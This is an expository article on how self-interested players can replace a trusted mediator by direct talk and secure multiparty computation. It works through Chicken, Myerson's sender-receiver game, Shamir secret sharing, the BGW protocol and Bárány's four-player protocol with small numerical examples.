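# Replacing a trusted mediator with cheap talk and secure multiparty computation

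## What a mediator does and what it means to replace one

In game theory, a mediator is a trusted party that helps self-interested players coordinate. It receives private messages from the players and privately recommends an action to each. It cannot enforce its recommendations, so it is useful only when following them is in each player's own interest. Auditing firms, trade associations, consultants and software can all fill this role. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) gives the example of RealPage, whose program combined non-public data from competing landlords and recommended apartment rents to them.

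Players often have reason to do without a trusted mediator. Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, point out that a mediator that collects everyone's private information ends up knowing all of it, whereas players who talk directly keep more of it to themselves. A mediator can also be hard to find or hire. Three companies in a negotiation can hire an auditor, but Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, observe that alliances on the internet shift constantly, and a group may lack the time to hire a mediator even if it knows one it trusts.

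Can the players reach the same outcomes as with a mediator by exchanging messages among themselves? Economists call such messages cheap talk. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) defines it as plain conversation that is unmediated and nonbinding and does not directly affect payoffs.

### The game of Chicken

The smallest useful example has two players and no private information. In Chicken, each player either dares (D) or chickens out (C), and both move at the same moment. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

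| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both players would do well at (C,C), but neither would stay there, because daring pays 5 instead of 4 if the other chickens out. In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently and none can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Chicken has three such equilibria. Two of them, (D,C) and (C,D), pay 5 to one player and 1 to the other. In the third, each player tosses its own fair coin to choose between C and D. Each then gets only 2 1/2 on average, because a quarter of the time both dare and get nothing.

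A public coin improves on this. If both players watch the same toss and play (C,D) on heads and (D,C) on tails, each has an expected payoff of 3. No mixture of the Nash equilibria gives both players an equal payoff above 3.

A mediator can do better still. It picks one of the three pairs (C,C), (C,D) and (D,C) with probability 1/3 each, and tells each player only its own action. If both obey, each player's expected payoff is (4 + 1 + 5)/3 = 3 1/3. Both players are in the same position, so to show that they will obey, it is enough to consider the row player.

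- If it hears D, the other player must have heard C. Obeying pays 5, the most the game offers, and switching to C would pay 4.
- If it hears C, the other player has heard C or D with equal probability. Obeying pays (4 + 1)/2 = 2 1/2. Switching to D pays (5 + 0)/2, which is also 2 1/2, so there is nothing to gain.

This works only because the recommendations are private. A row player who learned that the mediator had picked (C,C) would dare and get 5. A player who hears only C is indifferent between daring and not daring, so if the mediator picked (C,C) any more often than it picked each lopsided pair, that player would strictly prefer to dare. The highest equal payoff any mediator can achieve in this game is therefore 3 1/3.

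A distribution over joint actions with this property is a correlated equilibrium. Write p for the distribution, aᵢ for the action that player i hears, a₋ᵢ for the actions of the others and uᵢ for the payoff of player i. The condition is that, for every player i, every aᵢ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative bᵢ,

Σ p(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) · uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sums run over everything the others might be doing. Forges, in *Correlated Equilibria and Communication in Games*, traces the idea to papers by Robert Aumann from 1974 and 1987. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the condition, and so does every mixture of Nash equilibria.

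A mediator can leave the players worse off. In *Cryptography and Game Theory*, Dodis and Rabin replace (C,C) with (D,D) in the mediator's draw. Obeying the mediator is still optimal, but each player now expects a payoff of 2, less than in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. A mediator can make both better and worse outcomes stable, and the interesting ones are those the players would want.

### When players have private information

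In most applications, players also have private information, such as a cost, a valuation or a medical record, which game theorists call the player's type. The mediator now has to ask players for their types before it can advise them. Each player learns its type and sends the mediator a private report. The mediator then picks a joint action with probabilities that depend on all the reports, and tells each player its own part before everyone acts.

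Vida and Forges call a player sincere if it reports its true type, and obedient if it follows the recommendation. The mediator's rule is a communication equilibrium if being sincere and obedient is each player's best plan when the others are sincere and obedient too. This means a player must not be able to gain even by lying about its type and then disobeying the recommendation it receives. The concept comes from work by Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges in the 1980s.

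A small game shows how a lie can destroy useful communication and how a mediator can restore some of it. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) takes the game from Myerson. A Sender knows whether the state of the world is A or B, which are equally likely. A Receiver does not know, and must choose X, Y or Z. The Sender's payoff comes first:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
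| **State A** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **State B** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

With no information, the Receiver chooses Y, which is worth 2 to it, compared with 1 1/2 for X or Z. If the Receiver believed the Sender, it would choose X after hearing "A" and Z after hearing "B". But then a Sender in state B would get 0 for telling the truth and 1 for saying "A", so the Sender would say "A" in both states. The message would then carry no information, and the Receiver would go back to choosing Y.

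Now suppose the Sender reports the state to a mediator. After the report "B", the mediator recommends Y. After the report "A", it tosses a fair coin and recommends X or Y. In state B, the Sender gets 2 by telling the truth and 1 1/2 on average by lying. In state A, it gets 1 on average by telling the truth and 0 by lying, so it has no reason to lie in either state. A Receiver who hears X knows that the state is A and is willing to comply. A Receiver who hears Y believes the state is B with probability 2/3. Y and Z are then worth 2 each on average and X is worth 1, so the Receiver has no reason to disobey. The mediator raises the Sender's expected payoff from 1 to 1 1/2 and the Receiver's from 2 to 2 1/4.

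The plan fails without the coin. If the mediator recommended X after every report of "A", hearing Y would reveal state B, the Receiver would switch to Z, and a Sender in state B would again be better off lying. *Noisy talk* (2007) recounts Myerson's version, in which a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time supplies the randomness instead of the coin. Myerson (1987), in *Incentive Constraints and Optimal Communication Systems*, likewise found some noise essential in an example he credits to Farrell. The conditions for honesty and obedience are linear in the mediator's probabilities, so finding the best rule is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely.

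Sometimes a mediator cannot help, whatever rule it follows. Dai and Merotto study competing firms that set prices in a model with linear demand. When each firm's secret is its cost, a mediator cannot make any use of the firms' reports, whatever the distribution of costs. A high-cost firm wants a high price for itself, but its margin is thin, so it gains less than a low-cost firm when rivals raise their prices. These two effects work against each other when the mediator tries to reward honesty. When the secret is the strength of demand, a mediator can give firms a reason to report honestly if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average.

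By the revelation principle, which Vida and Forges state in its general form, any equilibrium outcome that players can reach by communicating, through any channel and for any length of time, is also the outcome of a communication equilibrium. Talk therefore cannot achieve more than a mediator can, and the remaining question is when it can achieve as much.

### Three games and a test for replacement

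Abraham and colleagues make the question precise with three games. In the underlying game, each player learns its type, and the players then simultaneously choose one action each. The game with a mediator adds a phase before players act in which they exchange messages with the mediator. In the cheap-talk game, they send messages to one another instead. Payoffs are the same function of types and actions in all three games, so messages affect payoffs only by influencing actions.

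A cheap-talk equilibrium implements an equilibrium with the mediator if, for every profile of types, it yields the same distribution over joint actions. An epsilon-implementation is slightly weaker because it allows a player to gain up to a small amount, epsilon, by deviating.

*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) illustrates the test with two players whose types are each 0 or 1. A player earns 1 if its action equals the product of the two types, and 0 otherwise. A mediator could collect the types and announce the product. Without a mediator, each player tells the other its type and computes the product itself. The actions are the same as with the mediator for every pair of types, and neither player can gain by deviating because both already earn the maximum.

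That case is easy because the players want the same thing and have nothing to hide. In Chicken, a protocol would have to let the two players generate a pair of actions together while each learns only its own action.

Abraham and colleagues also reject the assumption, common in economics, that everyone knows when the talking phase is over and then acts at once, because they consider it too strong to hold in practice. In their cheap-talk game, the players may talk forever, and one may act while others are still talking.

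### Why plain talk between two players falls short

Two players can toss a public coin just by talking. Each names 0 or 1 at the same moment, and in Chicken they play (C,D) if the sum is even and (D,C) if it is odd. As long as one of them picks at random, the other cannot bias the result. Each player's expected payoff is 3, and further talk cannot raise both payoffs above that.

The obstacle, as Vida and Forges explain, is that both players know every message that passes between them. When the conversation ends, they hold the same transcript. Each may have tossed coins in private, but anything that could link their choices went through the transcript, so the choices are statistically independent given the transcript. Each player can also work out from the transcript how likely the other is to play C or D, and picks a best response to those odds. Independent choices that are best responses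 to each other form a Nash equilibrium. Every transcript that can occur therefore leads to a Nash equilibrium of Chicken, and the conversation as a whole amounts to a public lottery over such equilibria.

The argument has three premises, and each suggests a way around its conclusion. The first is that there are only two players; with more, some can exchange messages that the others can't hear. The second is that the players have no private information. With private information, the analysis is more complicated, though Vida and Forges cite two-player games in which even unlimited talk cannot match a mediator. The third is that the players have unlimited computing power. An encrypted message may in principle determine what the other player will do, but a player with an ordinary computer cannot work this out in any reasonable time. Dodis and colleagues used this limit to prove that two players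 with limited computing power can obtain the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium without a mediator, provided that secure two-party protocols exist.

### Two traditions and one trusted party

Cryptographers arrived at the same trusted party through a different problem, secure multiparty computation. Each party i holds a private input xᵢ, and the parties want party i to learn the value fᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) and nothing more about the other inputs than that value reveals. Dodis and Rabin give the example of a sealed-bid auction: the auctioneer should learn the winner and the winning bid, the winner should learn that it won, and the losing bids should stay secret. With a trusted party this is trivial, since each bidder hands over its bid and waits for an answer.

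A protocol is secure if, for every attacker on the real protocol, there is a matching attacker in an ideal world with that trusted party, and no one can tell the two results apart. Each result consists of the honest parties' outputs together with everything the attacker has learned. An attacker can therefore achieve against the protocol only what was already possible against the trusted party.

A mediator fits this definition because it computes a function, partly random, from the reported types to the recommendations. A secure protocol for that function may not be enough to replace the mediator, because cryptography and game theory make different assumptions about how people behave. Cryptography assumes that some parties are honest and follow their instructions whatever their incentives, while others are malicious and may do anything. Game theory instead assumes that every player deviates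 exactly when doing so would increase their own payoff.

A cryptographic protocol can often detect a cheating party and finish the computation without it. In a game, a player caught cheating still chooses an action at the end and receives a payoff, so Dodis and colleagues stress that detecting the cheating achieves nothing unless the other players then respond in a way that lowers that payoff.

Another difference is that no secure protocol stops a party from entering a false input, because the party could have lied to the trusted party as well. Dodis and Rabin show the harm with the parity function, which indicates whether the number of ones among the parties' bits is odd or even. A party that wants the right answer and prefers that the others not have it reports the opposite of its true bit, receives the same wrong answer as everyone else, and reverses it in private. Cryptography protects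 the computation, but only the honesty conditions of a communication equilibrium would rule out the lie.

The fields also differ on collusion. Most game theory considers one deviator at a time, while cryptographers try to withstand coalitions that are as large as possible. Many protocols also need tools such as a broadcast channel or a public-key infrastructure (PKI). A broadcast channel guarantees that every player receives the same message and knows who sent it. A PKI is an agreed list of each player's public key, which lets anyone check a player's digital signature.

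### Coalitions, faulty players and threats

Abraham and colleagues combine the two views by requiring equilibria that withstand self-interested coalitions and unpredictable players at the same time. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, uses small games to distinguish the requirements.

Suppose each of several players chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, everyone gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets nothing. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches alone gets nothing instead of a payoff of 1, but any two players gain by switching together. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can profit by deviating together, so this one is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient.

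k-resilience has two forms, depending on what counts as profit. In the weaker form, no deviation makes every member of the coalition better off. The strong form rules out any deviation that makes even one member better off, which matters when a single player controls the others, for instance by hijacking their computers.

The definition also lets coalition members talk to each other, and this can undo an equilibrium. In an example from Abraham and colleagues, a player can pass and get 1, or guess another player's secret bit and get 5 if right and −5 if wrong. A blind guess yields 0 on average, so passing is better. But if the bit's owner is in the same coalition and can send one message, the owner can reveal the bit, and the guesser is then certain to get 5.

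Resilience protects against deviators who want to gain, but not against a player whose computer fails or who has motives that nobody foresaw. Halpern imagines a group at a bargaining table. If all stay, each gets 2. If some leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No one gains by leaving, so everyone staying is a k-resilient equilibrium for every k. An equilibrium is t-immune if no set of up to t players, whatever they do, can lower the payoff of the others. The bargaining equilibrium is not even 1-immune, because a single departure cuts the payoff of everyone who stays from 2 to 0.

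An equilibrium is (k,t)-robust if it is t-immune and also stays k-resilient whatever the t unpredictable players do, a condition that *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) spells out. Being k-resilient and t-immune separately is not enough. For example, suppose Ann can take a safe payoff of 1 or a gamble that pays 5 if Bob presses a button and 0 if he does not. Bob's payoff is always the same, and the plan is for Ann to play safe and Bob to leave the button alone. Neither can gain by deviating alone, and neither can hurt the other, so the plan is both 1-resilient and 1-immune. But if Bob presses the button anyway, Ann would rather gamble, so the plan is not (1,1)-robust. A Nash equilibrium is the special case k = 1 and t = 0. For larger k or t, robust equilibria often do not exist, although a mediator can make them possible. How large k and t can be once the players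 have replaced the mediator depends on the number of players and the tools available to them.

Many protocols also rely on a threat. A k-punishment strategy assigns each player an action such that, if all but k players carry out theirs, each of the remaining k gets strictly less than it would have in the equilibrium, whatever they do. In Chicken the punishment is to dare (D). A player who cheats during the talk and then faces D can get at most 1, which is less than the 3 1/3 it expected at the outset and even the 2 1/2 it expects after hearing C. The threat is easy to believe because the punisher gets 5 if the cheater plays C. Threats are less believable in games where punishment also hurts the punisher. The guessing game, for example, has an action that gives every player −1, including the one who takes it, so a cheater may well doubt that anyone would take it.

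## Computing the mediator's message on secret shares

The players can compute the mediator's message themselves without seeing one another's private reports. Each player splits its report into shares and gives one to every player. The players calculate with the shares, and each then collects only the shares of its own recommendation. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, proved that players can compute any function this way if each pair has a private channel and messages travel in fixed rounds. Their protocol, usually called BGW, works even if cheaters have unlimited computing power.

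### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need a separate lock to keep out each group of five, or 462 locks in total and 252 keys per scientist, so Shamir used a polynomial instead.

Two points determine a straight line, three determine a quadratic, and in general t + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree t. Suppose a dealer wants any t + 1 players to be able to recover a secret s, and any t players to learn nothing about it. The dealer picks random coefficients a₁, …, aₜ, forms the polynomial

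q(x) = s + a₁x + … + aₜxᵗ,

and privately gives player i the value q(i). The secret is q(0). All the arithmetic is modulo a prime p that is larger than both the secret and the number of players n, so only remainders after division by p count.

With p = 11, t = 1 and four players at the points 1 to 4, the dealer can share the number 3 by picking a random slope, say 2, and handing out the values of 3 + 2x modulo 11, which are 5, 7, 9 and 0. Players 1 and 2 can together work out that the line rises by 2 at each step, so its value at x = 0 is 3. Player 1 alone knows only that the line has the value 5 at x = 1. Exactly one slope fits that value for each possible secret from 0 to 10, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely however long player 1 spends computing.

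### Adding and multiplying

The players first write the mediator's rule as a sequence of additions and multiplications, then carry out the operations one at a time, holding shares of every intermediate result. Suppose someone has also shared the number 5, using the line 5 + 4x. The table shows what each player holds as the group adds and multiplies the two secrets.

| Player | Share of 3 | Share of 5 | Sum | Product | Masked product | New share of the product |
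|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Players can add two secrets without exchanging messages. Each player adds its own two shares, and the sums lie on the line 8 + 6x, which encodes 8. Multiplying a secret by a publicly known constant also requires no messages.

If each player multiplies its own two shares, the products lie on the polynomial (3 + 2x)(5 + 4x) = 15 + 22x + 8x², which is 4 + 8x² modulo 11. Its value at zero is 4, which is 15 modulo 11, so the products encode the right answer. But the polynomial is quadratic, so recovering the secret takes three players instead of two. Multiplying two such results would give a polynomial of degree 4, which takes five points to determine, and there are only four players.

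The products also leak information, because a product of two lines is not a random quadratic. If the players revealed all four products to read off the answer, player 1 would find that 4 + 8x² is zero at x = 4 and x = 7, so one of the original lines is zero at 4 and the other at 7. Using its own shares, 5 and 9, player 1 could then deduce that the secrets were either 3 and 5 or 4 and 1. If player 1 knew only that the product is 4, there would be ten possible pairs.

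Ben-Or and colleagues solve both problems together. To hide the pattern, each player picks a random quadratic whose value at zero is 0 and sends each player the quadratic's value at that player's point. Everyone adds the values they receive to their own product. If the quadratics add up to 3x + 5x², the masked products lie on 4 + 3x + 2x², which still encodes 4.

The players then lower the degree by dropping the x² term, which leaves 4 + 3x. They can do this without anyone seeing the polynomial because each new share is a fixed weighted sum of the masked products. For player 1, the sum is 6m₁ + m₂ + 5m₃ = 54 + 7 + 45 = 106, or 7 modulo 11, where mᵢ is player i's masked product. A weighted sum needs only addition and multiplication by constants, so the players can compute it on shares. Each player shares its masked product along a fresh random line, computes the weighted sum of the shares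 it receives, and sends the result to player 1, who recovers 7. The other players get their new shares in the same way, with different weights. Without the masking, dropping the x² term from 4 + 8x² would have left the constant 4, and every player would have received the secret product as its share.

This is enough if the players are semi-honest, meaning that they all follow the instructions but some may pool what they see to try to learn more. The masked products lie on a polynomial of degree 2t, so the group needs at least 2t + 1 players, and a semi-honest coalition must be smaller than half the group.

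Ben-Or and colleagues also proved that some functions allow no larger coalition. Their example is two players who each hold one bit and want to know whether at least one of the bits is 1. A player holding a 1 already knows the answer, so it must not learn anything about the other bit from the conversation. Any conversation that can occur when both bits are 1 must therefore be equally likely when only one bit is 1, whichever player holds it. Since each player chooses its messages using only its own bit, its own coin tosses and the conversation so far, the same conversation can also occur when both bits are 0. A player who holds a 0 and sees this conversation cannot tell whether the other bit is 0 or 1, and so cannot know the answer.

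### Drawing a recommendation and delivering it

Most mediators also need random numbers that no player knows or controls. To make one, each player secret-shares a random number, then adds up the shares it holds. The sum of the players' numbers is uniformly random if at least one player chose at random. The players need not choose simultaneously, as they would in a public coin toss, because no player can see the others' numbers when choosing its own.

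Players can use such a number to carry out the mediator's draw in Chicken. Suppose two of the four players are about to play Chicken and the other two only help with the computation. The group creates a shared random number r between 0 and 10. The values 0 to 2 stand for (C,C), 3 to 5 for (C,D) and 6 to 8 for (D,C), while 9 and 10 mean that the group must draw again. Any rule that assigns an action to each of the eleven values is a polynomial in r, so the players can compute shares of both actions by adding and multiplying. They reveal to everyone only whether they need another draw.

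To deliver the row player's recommendation, everyone sends their share of it to the row player, who uses the shares to compute the final polynomial's value at zero. The column player receives its own recommendation in the same way. Masking has made every other coefficient of the final polynomial random, so the recipient learns nothing from the shares except the recommendation.

### False shares and dishonest dealers

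A malicious player may send anything. Suppose the players want to recover the number 3 from the shares 5, 7, 9 and 0, but player 2 reports 8 instead of 7. If only players 1 and 2 combine their shares, they get the line 2 + 3x and don't notice that its secret, 2, is wrong. With a third player, the reported shares 5, 8 and 9 do not lie on one line, so the players know that someone has lied. But each pair of points gives a different line, with secrets 2, 3 and 6, and the players can't tell which is right. The fourth share lets them identify the correct secret, because only 3 + 2x passes through three of the four points.

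The same reasoning gives the general condition. The honest players supply at least n − t correct points, so the group looks for a polynomial of degree t that passes through at least that many. Two candidates would agree on at least n − 2t points. Different polynomials of degree t agree on at most t points, so there can be only one candidate if n − 2t > t, or n > 3t. Finding it despite the false values is a standard error-correction task. Asharov's *Foundations of Secure Computation* (2014) explains that Shamir's shares form a Reed-Solomon code, for which fast decoding methods exist.

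Error correction assumes that the original shares were consistent, but a dishonest dealer can hand out inconsistent ones. Suppose player 1 is the dealer and gives players 2, 3 and 4 the shares 7, 9 and 1, which do not lie on one line. When the players recover the secret, player 1 can claim that its own share is 5, 10 or 3, and the best-fitting line then gives the secret 3, 2 or 0, respectively. In a game, this would let a player choose which type to report after learning something about the others.

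Verifiable secret sharing removes this freedom. In the version that Asharov describes, the dealer hides the secret as the value S(0, 0) of a polynomial S(x, y). Player i receives two polynomials in one variable, S(x, i) and S(i, y). Any two players i and j can then check the dealer's work, because both can compute S(i, j) and S(j, i) from the polynomials they hold. For example, working modulo 11, the dealer might hide 3 in S(x, y) = 3 + x + 2y + 4xy. Player 2 receives 7 + 9x and 5 + 10y, and player 3 receives 9 + 2x and 6 + 3y. Player 2 puts x = 3 into its first polynomial and gets 1, and player 3 puts y = 2 into its second and also gets 1. Player 2's ordinary share of the secret is 7, the constant term of its first polynomial.

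Players who find a mismatch announce the values they hold, and the dealer must publish the polynomials of anyone whose announcement was wrong. The group accepts the sharing if at least n − t players are then satisfied, and otherwise rejects it. If the group accepts, at least n − 2t of the satisfied players are honest, which is more than t when n > 3t. Asharov proves that consistent polynomials held by t + 1 players fit exactly one S(x, y), so the dealer cannot change the secret afterwards.

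Multiplication needs a further safeguard. The products of shares lie on a polynomial of degree 2t, and four players have only one more point than they need to determine a quadratic. If one of them reports a false product, the others can tell that something is wrong but not who is responsible. Error correction alone would locate the false products only if n > 4t. When 3t < n ≤ 4t, each player has to share its product in a way that lets the others verify that it is the product of the player's two shares. This is the most complicated part of BGW, and the original paper gave only an outline. *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation* (Asharov and Lindell, 2011) gave the first complete proof of the protocol's security 23 years later, along with a new subprotocol for this step.

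If the players have only private channels, every protocol needs n > 3t. Asharov traces this to an older problem, Byzantine agreement, in which players must agree on a common value even though some of them send different messages to different players. If a third or more of the players are malicious, the honest ones cannot be sure they will agree even on what someone announced.

Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård independently found essentially the same results in 1988. Ben-Or and colleagues point out that players in the other protocol show they are behaving correctly by using zero-knowledge proofs, which convince others that a statement is true without revealing why, instead of error-correcting codes. These proofs leave an exponentially small chance of error, whereas BGW has none. The other protocol also works on single bits instead of large numbers, so arithmetic takes more rounds. Its number of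 rounds for multiplying two numbers grows with the logarithm of their length, while BGW needs a constant number.

### Larger coalitions

A broadcast channel removes the problem of agreeing on what someone announced. Tal Rabin and Michael Ben-Or showed in 1989 that, with such a channel and private channels between players, a group can compute any function with a very small probability of error, as long as fewer than half of the players are malicious.

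With so few honest players, error correction no longer identifies false shares, so the protocol adds a check to each share. Suppose player 2 holds the share 7. The dealer also gives player 2 a number u, called a tag, and gives player 1 a random secret number b together with c = u + 7b. When player 2 presents its share and tag, player 1 checks that the tag plus b times the share equals c. To pass off 8 as its share, player 2 would have to present the tag u − b, but it does not know b. Its chance of guessing right is 1 in 11 here and negligible with a large prime. Every other player holds a similar check, and the group accepts a share if at least t + 1 players vouch for it. All the honest players vouch for a true share, and the t malicious players are too few to get a false one accepted.

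Secret sharing of this kind cannot guarantee that the players recover the result once half of them are malicious. If any t malicious players must learn nothing from their shares, recovering the secret takes at least t + 1 players, but at most t are honest. The malicious players can therefore block the result by staying silent.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson had already taken a different route in 1987 in *How to Play any Mental Game*, assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any real computer. Given a description of a game with private information, their method produces a protocol for playing it that leaks nothing, provided a majority of the players are honest. In *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, they explain that without that majority, malicious players still cannot learn the honest players' inputs or make them accept a wrong answer, but they can suspend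 the computation. The others then know who did it, but may never get their results.

A common form of the protocol splits each secret bit into n random bits, one per player, that add up to it modulo 2, so n − 1 players together know nothing about it. Players can again add secrets without communicating, by adding their own pieces. To multiply, they need pieces of the product ab for each bit a held by one player and each bit b held by another. They use oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two values and a receiver takes one without revealing which. The sender picks a random bit r and offers r and r + a. The receiver takes the first if b is 0 and the second if b is 1, and gets r + ab. The sender keeps r, and the two pieces add up to ab modulo 2. Each player also proves in zero knowledge that every message it sends follows the protocol. Recovering a result takes all n pieces, so a single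 player can stop the others from recovering it by quitting, possibly after receiving their pieces. Asharov notes that without an honest majority, no protocol can guarantee fairness for every function.

### From a secure computation to an equilibrium

Cryptographers designed these protocols without considering payoffs, but a protocol that always delivers its results turns an equilibrium with a mediator into a cheap-talk equilibrium almost automatically. Security means that anything a coalition of up to t players can do in the protocol, it could also do with a trusted party, with the other players receiving the same recommendations and the coalition learning the same information. If the trusted party is the mediator, any profitable deviation from the protocol would therefore have a matching profitable deviation in the game with the mediator, which the original equilibrium rules out. Dodis and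 Rabin state this as a theorem for coalitions of up to k players. It requires that the equilibrium with the mediator be k-resilient even if coalition members show one another their recommendations, and that the protocol be secure against k malicious parties.

The argument does not depend on the size of the payoffs, so the same protocol works for every set of payoffs that makes the mediator's plan an equilibrium, and it requires no punishments. Abraham and colleagues point out that BGW therefore already replaced the mediator for large enough groups, although Ben-Or and colleagues did not consider payoffs. Protocols that have a small chance of error or rely on hard mathematical problems give only an epsilon-implementation, because a cheater might guess a tag or break the encryption by luck.

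Truthful reporting still depends on the honesty condition of the original equilibrium, because verifiable secret sharing only commits a player to the number it shared, whether or not that number is its true type. A player may also refuse to share anything, so the mediator's rule must specify what happens when a report is missing.

The honesty condition often fails when players want to know the value of a function and would rather the others did not. Dodis and Rabin describe two kinds of function for which some player would always do better to misreport or stay silent. In one, a player's input alone can settle the answer, as when the group asks whether anyone holds a 1 and the player does. In the other, a player can enter a false input and correct the answer in private, as with the parity function. If every player values the right answer so much that even a small risk of missing it outweighs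 the benefit of keeping it from the others, only these two kinds of function violate the condition, and majority voting, for example, satisfies it.

The protocol also cannot make anyone follow a recommendation. As with a mediator, obedience can depend on each player knowing only its own recommendation, so a leak during the computation could break the equilibrium even if no player values privacy for its own sake.

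Aborting is a problem when the protocol does not guarantee that everyone gets their results. Dodis and Rabin give the example of two players who draw their recommendations in Chicken this way, with the column player learning its recommendation first. If it hears D, it finishes the protocol and gets 5. If it hears C, which happens two-thirds of the time, it expects only 2 1/2 from continuing, so it may prefer to quit before the row player has learned anything. If the row player responds by playing C and D with the mediator's probabilities, 2/3 and 1/3, the column player can dare and expect 10/3. Quitting whenever it hears C therefore gives the column player an overall expected payoff of 5/3 + 20/9, or about 3.9, compared with 3 1/3 for always completing the protocol. If the row player instead always dared after an abort, the column player would not gain by quitting.

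## Private recommendations by talk alone with four or more players

Game theorists' own way of replacing the mediator began with a problem about poker. In *Mental Poker with Three or More Players*, Bárány and Füredi (1983) asked how people who can only telephone one another could deal a fair hand. Each player should learn only their own cards, just as a player with a mediator should learn only their own recommendation.

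### Dealing cards by telephone

In the three-player deal, player 3 secretly gives every card a code number. Players 1 and 2 each invent a private code for the cards and reveal it only to player 3. Player 3 then sends player 1 a table that converts the code numbers into player 2's code, and sends player 2 a table that converts them into player 1's code.

To deal a card to player 3, player 1 picks an unused code number and announces it. Only player 3 knows which card it stands for. To deal a card to player 1, player 2 picks an unused number, converts it into player 1's code and sends player 1 the result. Player 2 cannot read player 1's code. Player 3 can read every code but never hears the number.

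Two players cannot deal cards fairly by talk alone. If the messages a player has sent and received were consistent with two different hands, the opponent could not hold a card from either, since no card may end up in two hands. The player would then know more about the opponent's cards than their own hand reveals, which a fair deal forbids. The messages must therefore determine the player's hand, and the opponent, who has seen every message, can work it out.

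The method needs private channels and assumes that players do not collude. Players can detect cheating only after the game, when everyone reveals their random choices. This is too late in Chicken, because the players have already acted.

### Bárány's protocol for Chicken

Imre Bárány extended the idea from cards to joint actions and had the checks take place before anyone acts. *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992) proves that four or more players can draw a joint action by conversation alone, with each learning only its own part. *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024) sets out the protocol message by message. In this version, all four players receive a recommendation, and each of the six pairs of players shares a random secret. A shorter version is enough when only two of the four need a recommendation.

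Suppose Row and Column are about to play Chicken, and Kim and Lee have agreed to help. The group numbers the mediator's three pairs of actions: 1 is (C,C), 2 is (C,D) and 3 is (D,C). It then sets up six secrets, five of which are permutations, which are rules for relabelling the numbers 1 to 3.

| Secret | Who knows it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting number | Row, Column | 1 |
| Shuffle | Kim, Lee | 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 |
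| Row's disguise | Kim, Column | 1→1, 2→3, 3→2 |
| Column's disguise | Lee, Row | 1→2, 2→1, 3→3 |
| Row's mask | Kim, Lee, Column | 1→3, 2→2, 3→1 |
| Column's mask | Kim, Lee, Row | 1→3, 2→1, 3→2 |

To draw a pair, Row picks the starting number and tells Column, and Kim picks the shuffle and tells Lee. Here the shuffle turns 1 into 2, so the chosen pair is (C,D). Nobody knows this, because Row and Column don't know the shuffle and Kim and Lee don't know the starting number. The result is uniformly random if either Row or Kim chose at random.

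**The relabelling.** Row now needs to learn the chosen pair's disguised number. Only Kim knows both the shuffle and Row's disguise, and Row should not have to trust Kim alone. The mask therefore splits the information into two parts, each of which two people can supply. Kim and Lee both send Row the combined effect of applying the shuffle and then undoing the mask, which turns 1 into 2. Kim and Column both send the combined effect of applying the mask and then the disguise, which turns 2 into 3. The mask cancels out, leaving Row with the disguised number 3. Column gets the disguised number 1 in the same way, with Row and Lee supplying the second part.

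Kim and Column both send Row a key that lists Row's action for each disguised number: C for 1, D for 2 and C for 3. Row reads off C. Row can tell from the key that 2 stands for (D,C), but 1 and 3 could stand for (C,C) and (C,D) in either order, so Row still considers both pairs equally likely. Lee and Row both send Column a key that lists D for 1 and C for 2 and 3, so Column reads off D.

Once two people share each secret, every further message arrives in two copies from different senders, so a lone liar cannot change a recommendation unnoticed. If the copies differ, the recipient stops the conversation and reports the mismatch. In Gerardi's (2004) *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*, the players then check the record of past messages, identify the liar and hold the liar to the minmax payoff, the lowest that the others can force on a player. They do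 the same to a recipient who raises a false alarm. In Chicken, Column would punish a cheating Row by daring. Kim and Lee have no stake in the game, so they gain nothing by lying.

BGW also withstands one cheater among four players, but it needs no punishment because it corrects false messages. Bárány's protocol only detects false messages, so it relies on the threat of punishment and on a tamper-proof record of private messages, which ordinary speech does not provide.

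Three players are not always enough. Bárány found a three-player correlated equilibrium that no conversation with a finite set of messages can implement, though Forges later implemented it with a continuum of messages. Heller, Solan and Tomala (2012) proved in *Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games with public information* that three players are enough if all players have the same information at every point in the game.

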